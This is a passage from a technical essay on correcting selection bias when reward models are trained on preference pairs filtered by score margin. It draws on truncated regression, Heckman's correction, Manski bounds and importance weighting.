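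| Logistic | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Laplace | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Cauchy | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With Gaussian noise, the correction is a large improvement but incomplete. With Laplace noise, the ordinary loss already gives correct forecasts for close pairs, and the correction makes them underconfident. A developer who knew the noise was Gaussian could replace σ with the Gaussian distribution function, so the main difficulty is finding out the shape of the noise distribution.

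Accuracy or loss on held-out filtered pairs won't help much in choosing between the ordinary and corrected losses. A flexible reward model can learn Δ = 1.7 under the ordinary loss or Δ = 1 under the corrected one, and both give the same probability to every surviving label. Only additivity could distinguish the two sets of rewards, because if one adds up correctly across chains of comparisons, the other generally won't. Most preference datasets have few such chains.

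If the developer kept the size of each margin, a better check is to filter the surviving pairs again at a higher threshold, retrain with that threshold in the loss, and see whether the rewards change. With logistic noise, they shouldn't. With Gaussian noise, the corrected slope rises from 1.23 to 1.81 as the threshold goes from 2 to 4, which should be easy to see. With Laplace noise, it only falls from 0.57 to 0.51. Logistic and Laplace noise both have exponential tails and differ mainly near zero, where the filter has removed the data, so the developer needs some unfiltered ratings to tell them apart.

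### The threshold, the label and the reversals

The threshold in the loss must be on the same scale as the reward, so a threshold in marks has to be divided by the scale of the judge's noise. The judge's marks might vary by half a mark between runs or by three, and the developer can estimate this noise by having the judge rate the same pairs several times. The standard deviation of a logistic distribution is 1.81 times its scale, so if the gap for one pair varies with a standard deviation of 3.6 marks, the scale is 2 marks and a 2-mark threshold corresponds to τ = 1. Entering τ = 2 instead would overcorrect, leaving a slope of 0.83 for close pairs and making large reward differences about 1 too small.

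Ratings from repeated runs also measure only the judge's own inconsistency. If an AI judge is more consistent than people are with one another, the correction recovers the judge's log-odds, but forecasts of people's preferences may still be too confident.

The threshold can vary from pair to pair, as the income limit did in New Jersey. In the pipeline of Tsai and colleagues, the student's response needs a smaller lead than the teacher's. If τ₁ is the lead that the chosen response needed and τ₂ is the lead that the rejected one would have needed, the probability inside the loss becomes

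$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta-\tau_1)}{\sigma(\Delta-\tau_1)+\sigma(-\Delta-\tau_2)}$$

This covers the unequal leads but not the pipeline's other rule, that a chosen response must have a rating of at least 5. Whether a pair passes that rule depends on the level of the ratings as well as the gap between them, so the likelihood would need a model of the noise in each rating.

The loss also assumes that the same score labelled and selected the pairs. If crowd workers supplied the labels and an independent reward model supplied the margins, the surviving labels would need no correction, and applying it with τ = 2 would turn a correct forecast of 0.73 into 0.64. If a filter kept only labels that matched those of a second judge from the same population, the retained log-odds would be 2d and the right loss would be −log σ(2Δ). In general, the fix is to work out how the filter changes the log-odds and apply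 the same change to Δ inside the loss. This fails when the filter keeps only labels that agree with a fixed scorer, because every pair's retained log-odds are then infinite.

For the same reason, the correction works only if some reversals survive. If the surviving labels for a group of similar pairs all agree, the corrected loss, like the ordinary loss, has no finite minimum. For large Δ, the correction subtracts about 2 from the ordinary estimate, so an infinite estimate stays infinite.

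### Algorithms for more complicated filters

The corrected loss is easy to compute because the filter acts on one number. In general, the probability of surviving a filter can be an integral over an irregular region in many dimensions, with no usable formula. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and two colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that recovers the mean and covariances of a multivariate normal distribution from truncated data in polynomial time. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020), by the same four researchers, gives the first computationally efficient method for truncated linear regression.

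These methods use simulation instead of calculating the survival probability. At each training step, the algorithm draws simulated outcomes from the current model, discards those that the filter would have dropped, and compares the rest with the real data. If the remaining simulated outcomes are higher on average than the real ones, the algorithm lowers the prediction. On average, these adjustments follow the gradient of the truncated likelihood. The algorithm only has to check whether a given outcome would pass the filter, so it doesn't need a formula for the filter.

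This could be useful for preference data. With the pipeline of Tsai and colleagues, a developer could simulate noisy ratings for all six responses to a prompt, run the actual selection code on them, and use what it selects in the same way. The developer would still need to know how the ratings vary, including any errors that affect several responses at once.

Ilyas, Zampetakis and Daskalakis (2020), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Regression and Classification from Truncated Samples*, extended the approach to logistic and probit regression, where the data contain a category instead of a number. Ilyas, in *Recent work in Truncated Statistics*, explains the general likelihood in a talk. A hidden score z is the model's prediction h plus noise with density f, and z both determines the label and decides whether the case survives, with probability φ(z). The likelihood of a label is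 then

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{kept})=\frac{\int_{z\text{ gives this label}}f(z-h)\,\varphi(z)\,dz}{\int f(z-h)\,\varphi(z)\,dz}$$

For a reward model, h is Δ and z is the margin. If the noise is logistic, the label is the sign of z, and φ(z) is 1 when |z| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, this expression becomes the probability inside the corrected loss.

Ilyas warns that such losses can be non-convex, in which case standard convergence guarantees fail. The corrected loss has this problem too. At τ = 2, the loss for a single label is concave once the model favours the rejected response by more than about 1.5. It still falls steadily as Δ rises, so any one pair with conflicting labels has a single minimum. Ilyas and colleagues prove convergence for linear models using a weaker property than convexity and a version of gradient descent with a fixed step length. Non-convexity is probably a minor problem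 for a large network, because even the ordinary loss isn't convex in the network's weights. A more noticeable effect is that the gradient from a reversal, with respect to the reward difference, can reach about 1.5 times its maximum under the ordinary loss, so mislabelled pairs may do more damage.

The guarantees also require a linear function of fixed features, a known filter, and a reasonable chance that a typical case passes it. A reward model might meet the first condition if only a linear layer is trained on top of a frozen language model, but it doesn't if all its weights are trained.

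The published tests are fairly simple. Daskalakis's *Reducing ML Bias using Truncated Statistics* describes one that uses data on professional basketball players since 2000. Taller players scored slightly fewer points per game overall. When the data included only players averaging at least 8 points, taller players appeared to score more in an ordinary regression, but a truncated regression recovered the negative relationship. Another test used the results of earlier database queries to predict how many records later queries would return. Daskalakis also shows results for classifying faces by gender when some kinds of image are over-represented in the training set, but that method handles selection on the inputs and uses unlabelled images from the target population.

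### When the filter is unknown

People who download a preference dataset may not know how its creators filtered it. If the file includes the margins, a simple threshold is easy to find, because no pair will have a margin between −τ and τ. More complicated filters need a more general method, but earlier general methods required normally distributed features and still took exponential time. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations for filters that keep outcomes in a limited number of intervals. A margin filter has two such intervals, one for large wins by each response.

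Their algorithm starts with an ordinary regression, which is biased but close enough to build on. It uses this rough model to simulate outcomes without a filter, then looks for gaps between neighbouring real outcomes where many simulated ones fall. The filter probably removed data in those gaps. The algorithm then fits a truncated regression using this estimate of the filter. In simulations with ten features and a filter made of five intervals, it approached the true coefficients almost as quickly as a method that was given the filter.

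The method needs Gaussian noise and the size of each outcome, so it doesn't work on a file that lists only chosen and rejected responses. Kouridakis and colleagues name logistic regression with an unknown filter as a next step. A better algorithm may not be enough for a flexible reward model, because different thresholds, paired with different reward scales, can fit the surviving labels equally well.

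Sometimes the filter follows no fixed rule. Annotators might quietly skip comparisons they find difficult, for reasons only partly related to the responses. *Semiparametric Correction for Endogenous Truncation Bias with Vox Populi Based Participation Decision* (Billfeld and Kim, 2018) addresses this kind of problem, where nobody records who dropped out or why. Their method uses a separate survey of experts, who say whether people in their own group would typically take part. For preference data, the equivalent would be to ask annotators which kinds of pairs they tend to skip. Billfeld and Kim tested the method only on simulated data.

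None of these researchers describes a test on a reward model, and no published reward model seems to have been trained with the corrected loss. The earlier HelpSteer2 experiment could test it with only one more model, trained on the same-score set, where one annotator's ratings determine both the label and the margin. With the ordinary loss and a threshold of 2, the model is expected to forecast 0.67 for a 60/40 pair. If the annotators' noise is close to logistic, the corrected loss should lower that forecast to about 0.60. A forecast well below 0.60 would suggest that the correction is too strong for the way annotators actually vary.

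## Heckman's correction and bounds when the dropped pairs are known

A developer who logs the pairs that a filter drops has censored data, because the prompts and responses are still available even if the labels are not. Someone who downloads a filtered dataset has truncated data, with no record of the dropped pairs. Heckman's correction, the best-known remedy for selection bias, requires the log because it starts by estimating how likely each kind of pair was to survive the filter. Billfeld and Kim point out that this can't be estimated from truncated data, which contain no information about the missing cases.

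If the log also includes the AI judge's ratings, a developer with a single-score filter needs no correction, because the ratings supply the missing labels and the developer can train on every pair. If the log has only the text, the developer can still add each dropped pair to the likelihood, using the probability that its margin fell short of the threshold. With logistic noise this is 1 − σ(Δ − τ) − σ(−Δ − τ), the same as the probability of a tie in the Rao–Kupper model. For a pair with d = 1 and a threshold of 2, 1,000 judgements carry as much information as about 580 unfiltered labels if the dropped ones aren't logged, and about 1,120 if they are. The second figure exceeds 1,000 because an ordinary label doesn't show whether the winner's margin reached the threshold.

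Heckman's method is meant for a different case, in which the dropped pairs have no labels and were dropped because of a separate decision, such as an annotator's choice to skip them.

### Heckman's two steps

James Heckman developed the method in the 1970s to study women's wages and working hours. Wage data exist only for women who have jobs, and women with better wage offers are more likely to work. Suppose small children keep some women at home but don't affect what employers offer. The mothers who work anyway will tend to be those with the best offers, so a regression on working women will make small children appear to raise wages.

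The model has two equations. The selection equation gives each case a score s, based on features such as the number of children, and the case stays in the data if s + u is above zero, where u is a random error with variance 1. The outcome equation sets the wage y equal to xβ + ε, where x stands for features such as education, β for their effects and ε for a second error. The two errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, selection does not bias the estimates. Otherwise, the average outcome among the cases that stay is

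$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\text{kept}]=x\beta+\rho\,\sigma_\varepsilon\,\lambda(s),\qquad \lambda(s)=\frac{\phi(s)}{\Phi(s)}$$

Here σ_ε is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of a standard normal variable. The inverse Mills ratio λ(s) is the average u among surviving cases with score s. It is 0.20 when a case has a 90 percent chance of surviving, 0.80 at 50 percent and 1.75 at 10 percent.

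*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as a missing variable, λ, and corrects for it in two steps. The first step fits a probit model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome using Φ, to all the cases, kept and dropped, to estimate s, and so λ, for each one. The second step fits an ordinary regression to the kept cases with λ as an extra feature. If the assumptions hold, the λ term accounts for the effect of selection, and the estimates of β are right in large samples.

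Greene, in *Limited Dependent Variables*, applies the method to 753 married women, of whom 428 had jobs. The estimated effect of education on wages was 0.48 in an ordinary regression, 0.42 with the two-step correction, and 0.46 when both equations were fitted at once by maximum likelihood under the same assumptions as the two-step method. The estimates of ρ were −0.34 for the two-step method and −0.13 for maximum likelihood, and the second was not significantly different from zero. Greene calls the differences surprisingly large. Results like these make it hard to tell whether selection was a problem.

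### Yes-or-no outcomes

A preference label records a choice instead of an amount. Van de Ven and van Praag (1981), in *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance*, extended the selection model to outcomes of this kind. According to Greene, they did so by adding λ to a probit model. Greene's own work took the same shortcut in 1994, but the textbook now rejects it, because λ is the right adjustment only for a linear model. With normal errors, the probability that judges prefer the first response, given that the pair survived, is

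$$P(\text{first preferred}\mid\text{kept})=\frac{\Phi_2(\Delta,s;\rho)}{\Phi(s)}$$

where Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b. If ρ is zero, this reduces to Φ(Δ), the forecast without selection.

To train a reward model this way, a developer would add a second output that predicts s from the text of the pair. A surviving pair contributes −log Φ₂(Δ, s; ρ) to the loss if the first response won and −log Φ₂(−Δ, s; −ρ) if the second won. A dropped pair contributes −log(1 − Φ(s)). The *heckprobit* command in the statistics package Stata maximises the same likelihood. After training, the forecast for any pair is Φ(Δ).

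Suppose annotators compare a cautious response with a blunt one on a distressing topic. They would split evenly if everyone answered, but those who would prefer the cautious response are more likely to skip the pair. Let the correlation between answering and a preference for the cautious response be −0.5.

| Annotators who answer | Inverse Mills ratio | Cautious response preferred, among those who answer |
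|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 49.6% |

The shortcut with λ is fairly accurate here. With ρ as the coefficient on λ, it gives 34 or 35 percent in the first row, where the correct figure is 33. If the correlation were −0.9, it would give 24 percent instead of 14.

### A variable that affects only selection

The correction works best with a variable that affects whether a pair survives but not which response people prefer. Econometricians call this an exclusion restriction because the variable is excluded from the outcome equation. In the example, the variable could be the time of day. Suppose the pairs arrive in random order, and annotators answer 90 percent of them early in a shift but only 50 percent at the end. The cautious response's share then drops from 46 to 33 percent. Because the order is random, the drop must come from who answers, and the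 model can estimate what the share would be if everyone did. This fails if tired annotators also start to prefer shorter responses, because the time of day then affects the outcome too.

Without such a variable, a researcher who sees 46 percent on one kind of pair and 33 percent on another can't easily tell whether people's preferences differ or only their willingness to answer. Only the curvature of λ can then help distinguish the two, and it is slight. For survival chances between 16 and 84 percent, λ has a correlation of about −0.99 with s, so a regression can hardly separate λ from the features that predict s.

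Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method, often to study prison sentences, whose length is known only for offenders who go to prison. Only four had a potentially valid exclusion restriction. In two earlier studies, the correction term had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime, and the researchers could fit the model only by leaving severity out of the equation for sentence length. Since severity is an obvious influence on sentence length, leaving it out probably distorted the results more than the selection did.

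*Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997) surveys simulation studies of the method and recommends checking for this kind of overlap first. Where the overlap is a problem, an ordinary regression on the selected cases is the most robust of the simple methods, even though it ignores selection. A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies widely from sample to sample.

An exclusion restriction doesn't guarantee a precise estimate either. The Stata manual's example has 95 families and a variable, income, that affects only selection. The estimate of ρ is −0.70, but its 95 percent interval covers nearly the whole possible range, from −0.999 to 0.96.

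The assumption of normal errors matters most when there is no exclusion restriction. Honoré and Hu (2018), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, say it is well understood that the classical selection model then has no unique solution unless the researcher assumes a particular error distribution. They calculate bounds instead. Bushway and colleagues consider the two-step version of Heckman's correction more robust to non-normal errors than maximum likelihood, while Greene argues that it isn't, because both versions rely on the same bivariate normal distribution.

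These problems are worse for a reward model. In a wage regression, the effects of education and experience are linear by assumption, so any remaining curvature that matches λ can count as evidence of selection. But a neural network can give Δ almost any shape, including that of λ, so without a variable that affects only selection, the reward model could fit the surviving labels equally well with or without a selection effect.

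### Which filters the model describes

Bushway and colleagues distinguish explicit selection, which depends on the outcome itself, from incidental selection, which depends on a second variable. Heckman's model covers incidental selection. Filtering on a single noisy score is explicit selection, because the margin that sets the label also determines whether the pair stays. Once the margin is known, there is no separate error u to model.

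The filter also removes pairs from the middle of the distribution. For an evenly matched pair, it keeps large errors in either direction and drops small ones, so the error has zero correlation with whether the pair is kept, even though it completely determines the outcome. For other pairs, the filter favours labels for the better response, so the sign of the correlation depends on which response is better, and a single ρ can't represent both signs. If the responses come in random order, the data fit ρ and −ρ equally well. A developer who got an estimate near zero might conclude that the filter did no harm, even though it had stretched every reward difference in the dataset.

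Skipped pairs fit Heckman's model better, as long as the two responses have fixed roles, such as cautious and blunt, so that ρ means the same thing for every pair. Heckman's model can also fit when a second judge decides which pairs to keep. For example, a pipeline might send a pair to annotators only if an AI judge rates the new model's response at least as highly as the old model's. If the judge and the annotators both overrate long responses for reasons the reward model can't detect, their errors are correlated, and ρ measures that correlation. Small random changes to the judge's cut-off would provide the exclusion restriction.

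### A test on search clicks

The nearest precedent for using Heckman's method on preference data comes from research on search engines. People can click only on results that the engine shows them, so relevant documents with a low rank never get a click. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) kept the unseen documents in the training data. They used a probit model to estimate each document's chance of appearing among the top k results, then added the inverse Mills ratio to a linear model of clicks.

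Ovaisi and colleagues tested their method on Yahoo search data with expert relevance ratings and simulated the clicks. The simulated users saw only the first k documents, with k between 1 and 30. Their chance of noticing a document fell with its rank r as 1/r^η, so with η = 1 they would notice the tenth document one time in ten. Ovaisi and colleagues compared the method with an existing one that gives more weight to clicks on lower-ranked documents.

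On the smaller of two datasets, Heckman's method ranked documents better than the weighting method when η was 0 or 0.5. At η = 1, it gave relevant documents a better average rank but did worse on a measure that focuses on the top ten. At η = 1.5, it did worse on both. When 10 percent of the clicks landed on irrelevant documents, the weighting method's rankings worsened much more than those of Heckman's method, which then did better on both measures for η up to 1. On the larger dataset, which had about 473,000 training documents and no click noise, Heckman's method did better at every η tested from 0.5 to 2.

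These results are encouraging for ranking but are weak evidence that the method removed selection bias. Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both equations, so they had no exclusion restriction. The simulated engine also used a ranker based on those features, and not on the clicks, to choose which documents to show. This resembles a margin filter that ignores the labels, which reduces coverage but doesn't distort the remaining labels. The gains may have come from λ acting as an extra feature that recorded how the old ranker had scored each document. The final click predictions also include the λ term, which Heckman's model omits when predicting for an unselected population. The tests measured only ranking, so they don't show whether the predicted click probabilities were accurate.

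### Bounds that need no selection model

Charles Manski took a different approach, which was to ask what the data show if the researcher assumes nothing about why cases are missing. For any group of pairs,

$$P(\text{first})=P(\text{kept})\,P(\text{first}\mid\text{kept})+P(\text{dropped})\,P(\text{first}\mid\text{dropped})$$

where "first" means that judges prefer the first response. A log of dropped pairs supplies everything except the last term, which has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the filter kept 60 percent of the pairs in a bin, and judges preferred the first response in 80 percent of those. The kept pairs contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If judges would have preferred the second response in every dropped pair, the full frequency is 0.48. If they would always have preferred the first, it is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88.

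Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, illustrates the method with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. Any number of the 42 missing men could also have had one, so the share of all 106 with a home was between 21/106 and 63/106, or 0.20 and 0.59. The interval is always as wide as the share of missing cases, here 42/106. Manski suggests that econometricians had overlooked such a simple result partly because they were fixated on single estimates.

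To check calibration with the bounds, a developer also runs the reward model on the dropped pairs and sorts all the pairs into bins by forecast. If the forecast in the example bin is 0.90, the model is overconfident whatever the dropped labels would have been. But a model that learned the kept labels perfectly would forecast 0.80, and it would always pass, because the dropped pairs might have split the same way as the kept ones. The bounds show only that its forecast in this bin is at most 0.32 too high or 0.08 too low.

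For strong preferences, tight bounds on the preference frequency can still leave the reward difference uncertain. If the filter kept 95 percent of the pairs in a bin and 99 percent of their labels favour the first response, the frequency over all pairs in the bin is between 0.94 and 0.99. The reward difference, in log-odds, is then between 2.8 and 4.6.

### Assuming that dropped pairs are closer to even

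A developer who drops pairs with small margins presumably believes that they are closer to an even split than the kept pairs. If that belief is right, the first response's share of the dropped pairs in the bin with 60 percent kept is between 0.5 and 0.8. The full frequency is then between 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80. This interval is less than a third as wide as the one without the assumption, and a forecast of 0.80 can be at most 0.12 too high.

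This assumption holds for a filter on a single score with logistic noise. With d = 1 and a threshold of 2, the dropped judgements split 68/32 and the kept ones 85/15. But this filter drops 68 percent of the judgements, so even the narrower interval runs from 0.61 to 0.85, around a true value of 0.73.

The assumption can fail with Cauchy noise, because rare, enormous errors produce most of the large margins. Suppose the noise has a density of 1/4 at zero, as in the earlier comparison of noise shapes, with a noiseless gap of 1 and a threshold of 4. The kept judgements then split 62/38 and the dropped ones 74/26. The assumption also fails for filters that remove the clearest pairs, such as the small-gap selection of Qi and colleagues.

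Agreement filters can violate the assumption in the other direction. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer the first response, and an AI judge, whose errors are independent of theirs, prefers it 73 percent of the time. The filter keeps 55 percent of the labels, and 80 percent of those favour the first response, much as in the example bin. But only 36 percent of the dropped labels favour it, because in most disagreements the annotator picks the second response and the judge picks the first. Under the assumption, the full frequency would be between 0.66 and 0.80, but it is actually 0.60.

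If the second judge came from the same population as the annotators, the disagreements would split evenly, because each judge would be equally likely to be the one who preferred the first response, even if their errors were correlated. The developer could then find the full frequency by counting each dropped pair as half a win for each response, which gives the lower end of the narrower interval. If the judges come from different populations, the same calculation gives the average of their preferences.

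### Pairs that almost always survive

Manski's interval is very narrow for pairs that the filter almost never drops. If 99 percent of a group survives, the full frequency is known to within 0.01, with no assumption about the noise. Econometricians call this identification at infinity, because the chance of survival approaches 1 only as the selection score s grows without limit. *Selection Without Exclusion* notes that researchers can't rely on this argument if the score has an upper limit.

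In a wage study, the argument can be enough to estimate β because the equation is linear, so the researcher can estimate the effect of education among people who are almost certain to work and apply it to everyone. With a margin filter, only pairs with very strong preferences almost always survive. At a threshold of 2 with logistic noise, a pair needs a true difference of about 6.6 for 99 percent of its judgements to survive, and judges would agree on such a pair 99.9 percent of the time. An evenly matched pair keeps only 24 percent of its judgements. Pairs with very strong preferences don't determine how steeply a flexible reward model's forecasts should rise near the decision boundary.

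Even for the clear pairs, the model learns nearly the right probability but the wrong reward difference. At d = 6, the filter keeps about 98 percent of judgements but removes most of the losses, so the learned reward difference is still too large by 2, as calculated earlier.

The argument is more useful when annotators skip pairs, because they can still disagree about a pair that nearly all of them answer. For example, 99 percent of annotators might compare two short, harmless replies to a simple request and split 55/45. Their labels would be good evidence about close pairs of that kind, but wouldn't show how people would judge the long or distressing pairs that annotators tend to skip.

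## Weighting, random retention and recalibration on unfiltered pairs

The truncated likelihood, Heckman's method and bounds are all applied after a filter has removed pairs. A developer who still controls the filter can instead keep a random sample of the weak pairs and give them more weight in training. The idea comes from studies that deliberately select on the outcome and then correct for that selection.

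### Sampling by outcome on purpose

A random sample of households may contain few people who commute by bus. A researcher who wants to know why people choose the bus might therefore interview passengers at bus stops and drivers in car parks. Econometricians call this choice-based sampling, because a person's choice affects their chance of entering the data. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, corrected for it by weighting each case by its outcome's share of the population divided by that outcome's share of the sample.

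King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend the same design for studying wars. Their data on pairs of countries since World War II contain 303,814 cases, of which 1,042 were at war. Suppose a researcher keeps all the war cases and a random 2,084 of the peaceful ones. Wars make up 0.34 percent of the population but 33 percent of the sample, so each war case gets a weight of 0.010 and each peaceful case gets a weight of 1.49.

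A logistic model doesn't need the weights. In the retained data, the log-odds of an outcome equal the true log-odds plus the log of a ratio, which is the chance of keeping a case with that outcome divided by the chance of keeping a case without it. Here the researcher keeps every war and 0.69 percent of the peaceful cases, so the extra term is log(1/0.0069), or about 5, for every case. Because this term is constant, it changes only the model's intercept, the part of the log-odds that doesn't depend on the features. The researcher subtracts 5 from the intercept and leaves the other coefficients alone. If the uncorrected model gives two countries a 50 percent chance of war, the corrected chance is 0.7 percent.

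Medical researchers use this result in case-control studies, which compare patients with people who don't have the disease. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that an ordinary logistic model fitted to such data gives the right odds ratios and standard errors, just as it would if the researchers had followed healthy people to see who fell ill.

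### Preference pairs have no intercept

A reward model's Δ is the difference between two responses' scores, so swapping the responses flips its sign, and it can't include an intercept. If the responses come in random order, sampling pairs on the label alone doesn't harm calibration.

Suppose 100 judges see response A first, another 100 see B first, and 60 in each group prefer A. A filter keeps every vote for the first-listed response but only a tenth of the votes for the second. It keeps 60 votes for A and 4 for B from the first group, and 6 for A and 40 for B from the second. The total is 66 to 44, still a 60/40 split. The filter's bias towards the first-listed response cancels out because the order is random. If one language model's responses always came first, a reward model that recognised their style could learn to score them too high by log 10, or about 2.3.

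This result doesn't cover filters that use the label and the margin together. With logistic noise and a threshold of 2, a filter on a single noisy score keeps 26 percent of the better response's wins and 22 percent of its losses when d = 0.2, but 77 percent of the wins and 14 percent of the losses when d = 3. Subtracting a constant can't remove the extra term in the log-odds, because it is 0.15 for the close pair and 1.7 for the clear one.

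King and Zeng warn against a similar mistake in medicine. A study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease has selected the patients, but not the comparison group, partly on their inclination to seek care. The standard corrections require random selection within each outcome.

### Why a hard threshold defeats weighting

Inverse-probability weighting handles selection that depends on more than the outcome. A judgement that had a one in four chance of passing the filter gets a weight of 4, so that it represents itself and three similar judgements that were removed. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the full data.

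With a hard threshold, the probability of keeping a judgement is 1 if its margin is large enough and 0 otherwise. Every kept judgement gets a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing, and no choice of weights can represent the kinds of judgement that are never kept. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that a weighted estimate of the average loss is then too low by exactly the amount the excluded cases would have contributed.

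When an AI judge's scores vary between runs, a close pair that fails the filter once might pass the next time, so its chance of survival isn't zero. But the chance that a win or a loss survives then depends on d, which the reward model is supposed to estimate. Calculating the weights would therefore require an assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, as the corrected loss does.

### Keeping a tenth of the weak pairs

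Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simple way to give every case some chance of selection. The developer picks a case at random with a small probability and otherwise follows the usual rule. For a margin filter, this could mean keeping all judgements with a margin of at least τ, plus a random 10 percent of the rest, each given a weight of 10.

In the earlier example with d = 1 and 1,000 judgements, a threshold of 2 keeps 269 wins and 47 losses and drops 462 wins and 222 losses. A random tenth of the dropped judgements is about 46 wins and 22 losses. Weighting each of these by 10 brings the totals close to the original 731 wins and 269 losses, so the model learns 0.73 instead of 0.85. The method works for any shape of noise because the developer set the survival probabilities.

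Weighting increases variance. The random errors in ten separate labels partly cancel out, which can't happen when a single label is given a weight of 10. The table shows how many ordinary, unfiltered labels would estimate the reward difference as precisely as 1,000 judgements after each treatment.

| True difference d | Labels left after 10% retention | Ordinary labels they are worth with weights | Corrected loss, no retention |
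|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 314 | 127 | 740 |
| 1 | 385 | 126 | 580 |
| 3 | 764 | 118 | 230 |

The corrected loss is far more precise if the noise really is logistic.

For calibration, keeping all the clear judgements and a random tenth of the weak ones is hardly better than keeping a random tenth of all judgements. The simpler rule leaves 100 labels, which need no weights. At d = 1, the first rule keeps 285 more, but they add only as much precision as 26 unweighted labels. Keeping all the clear judgements and half the weak ones, with a weight of 2 on the weak ones, works much better. It leaves about 660 labels, which give as much precision as 560 unweighted ones.

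Training without the weights doesn't work when one noisy score sets both the label and the margin. With 10 percent retention and no weights, the model in the example would learn 0.82, only slightly better than the 0.85 it learns with no retention. A developer who trusts the logistic assumption could instead put the retention rate into the likelihood. At d = 1, the 385 labels would then be as informative as about 640 ordinary ones. Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, likewise notes that Manski and Lerman's weights don't use all the information in a choice-based sample.

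If the margin is computed without the labels, the filter only reduces coverage, so the retained pairs are useful even with a weight of 1. Weights then matter only if the network can't fit both the close and the clear pairs.

### Whether neural networks respond to weights

These calculations assume that the trained model matches the weighted frequencies. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that neural networks may not match them. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had mostly disappeared.

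Their explanation starts from theory about linear classifiers. Once a classifier gets every training example right, further training keeps scaling up its outputs, and the examples nearest the boundary account for most of the remaining loss. Gradient descent then approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Counting an example ten times doesn't change its position, so the final boundary is the same. For a reward model, the equivalent is a retained close pair whose label the network has memorised. Its loss is so close to zero that multiplying it by ten makes little difference.

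Example weights can lose their effect even when labels conflict, if the network can memorise the conflicting labels. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels, the example weights still had little lasting effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, which is another argument for thinning out the clear pairs instead of giving extra weight to the weak ones.

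Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a more hopeful result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They prove that a linear model has a single, finite solution on the part of the data it can't separate, and that this solution depends on the weights. A reward model that consists of a linear layer on a frozen language model could have such a solution if its training data contain enough conflicting labels.

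*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure of importance weighting to the logistic loss, which shrinks exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident. The paper replaces it with a loss that shrinks like a power of the confidence, so the weights affect the final boundary even when the network fits every label. Test accuracy was up to 9 percent better than with a weighted cross-entropy loss. In a reward model, however, σ(Δ) would no longer be the right forecast, because the new loss isn't a log-likelihood. In one of the paper's theoretical results, the best weights were the cube of the unbiased ones, about 1,000 instead of 10. Such weights may produce a good boundary, but they don't preserve the match to observed frequencies that calibration needs.

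Training length may matter more than either reply. Developers often train reward models for a single epoch to limit overfitting. In that epoch, the model computes the gradient for each label before training on it, so it can't have memorised the label, and the weight multiplies a real error. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

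It is therefore plausible that weights work in one-epoch reward model training, though these experiments don't test it. But current reward models are much larger than BERT and may memorise faster. A response that appears in several pairs also gives the model more than one chance to memorise it. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, could cancel part of the effect of a weight of 10.

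*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights in reward model training to correct for a change in the mix of responses, not for distorted labels. As a policy changes, it produces responses unlike the ones that people labelled, so the method retrains the reward model with more weight on labelled responses that resemble the new policy's.

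### When removing bias made models worse

Farquhar and colleagues tested weighting in active learning, where a developer chooses which examples to label, usually the most informative ones. For linear regression, weights that removed the selection bias improved predictions. For a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, similar weights made test loss and accuracy slightly worse, even though the weighted estimate of the loss was unbiased and had no more variance than the biased one.

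They attribute this to two errors that had been cancelling. Active learning selects hard examples, which makes the average loss look higher than it is. Overfitting makes the training loss lower than the loss on new data. In the neural network, the two errors were of similar size, so removing the selection error left nothing to offset the overfitting error.

This argument probably doesn't apply to large-margin filters, because they select easy examples. For a pair with d = 1, a calibrated forecast has an average loss of 0.58 over all judgements but 0.46 over those that pass a threshold of 2. The filter and overfitting both make the loss look too low, so the two errors add together. A filter that selects small gaps is closer to active learning, so the cancellation might occur there.

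Active learning of rewards also tends to avoid the worst problem with margin filters, which is that the selection can depend on the answer. Zhou and Biyik, for example, choose each pair before anyone has answered, based on how much they expect to learn about the reward model from the answer.

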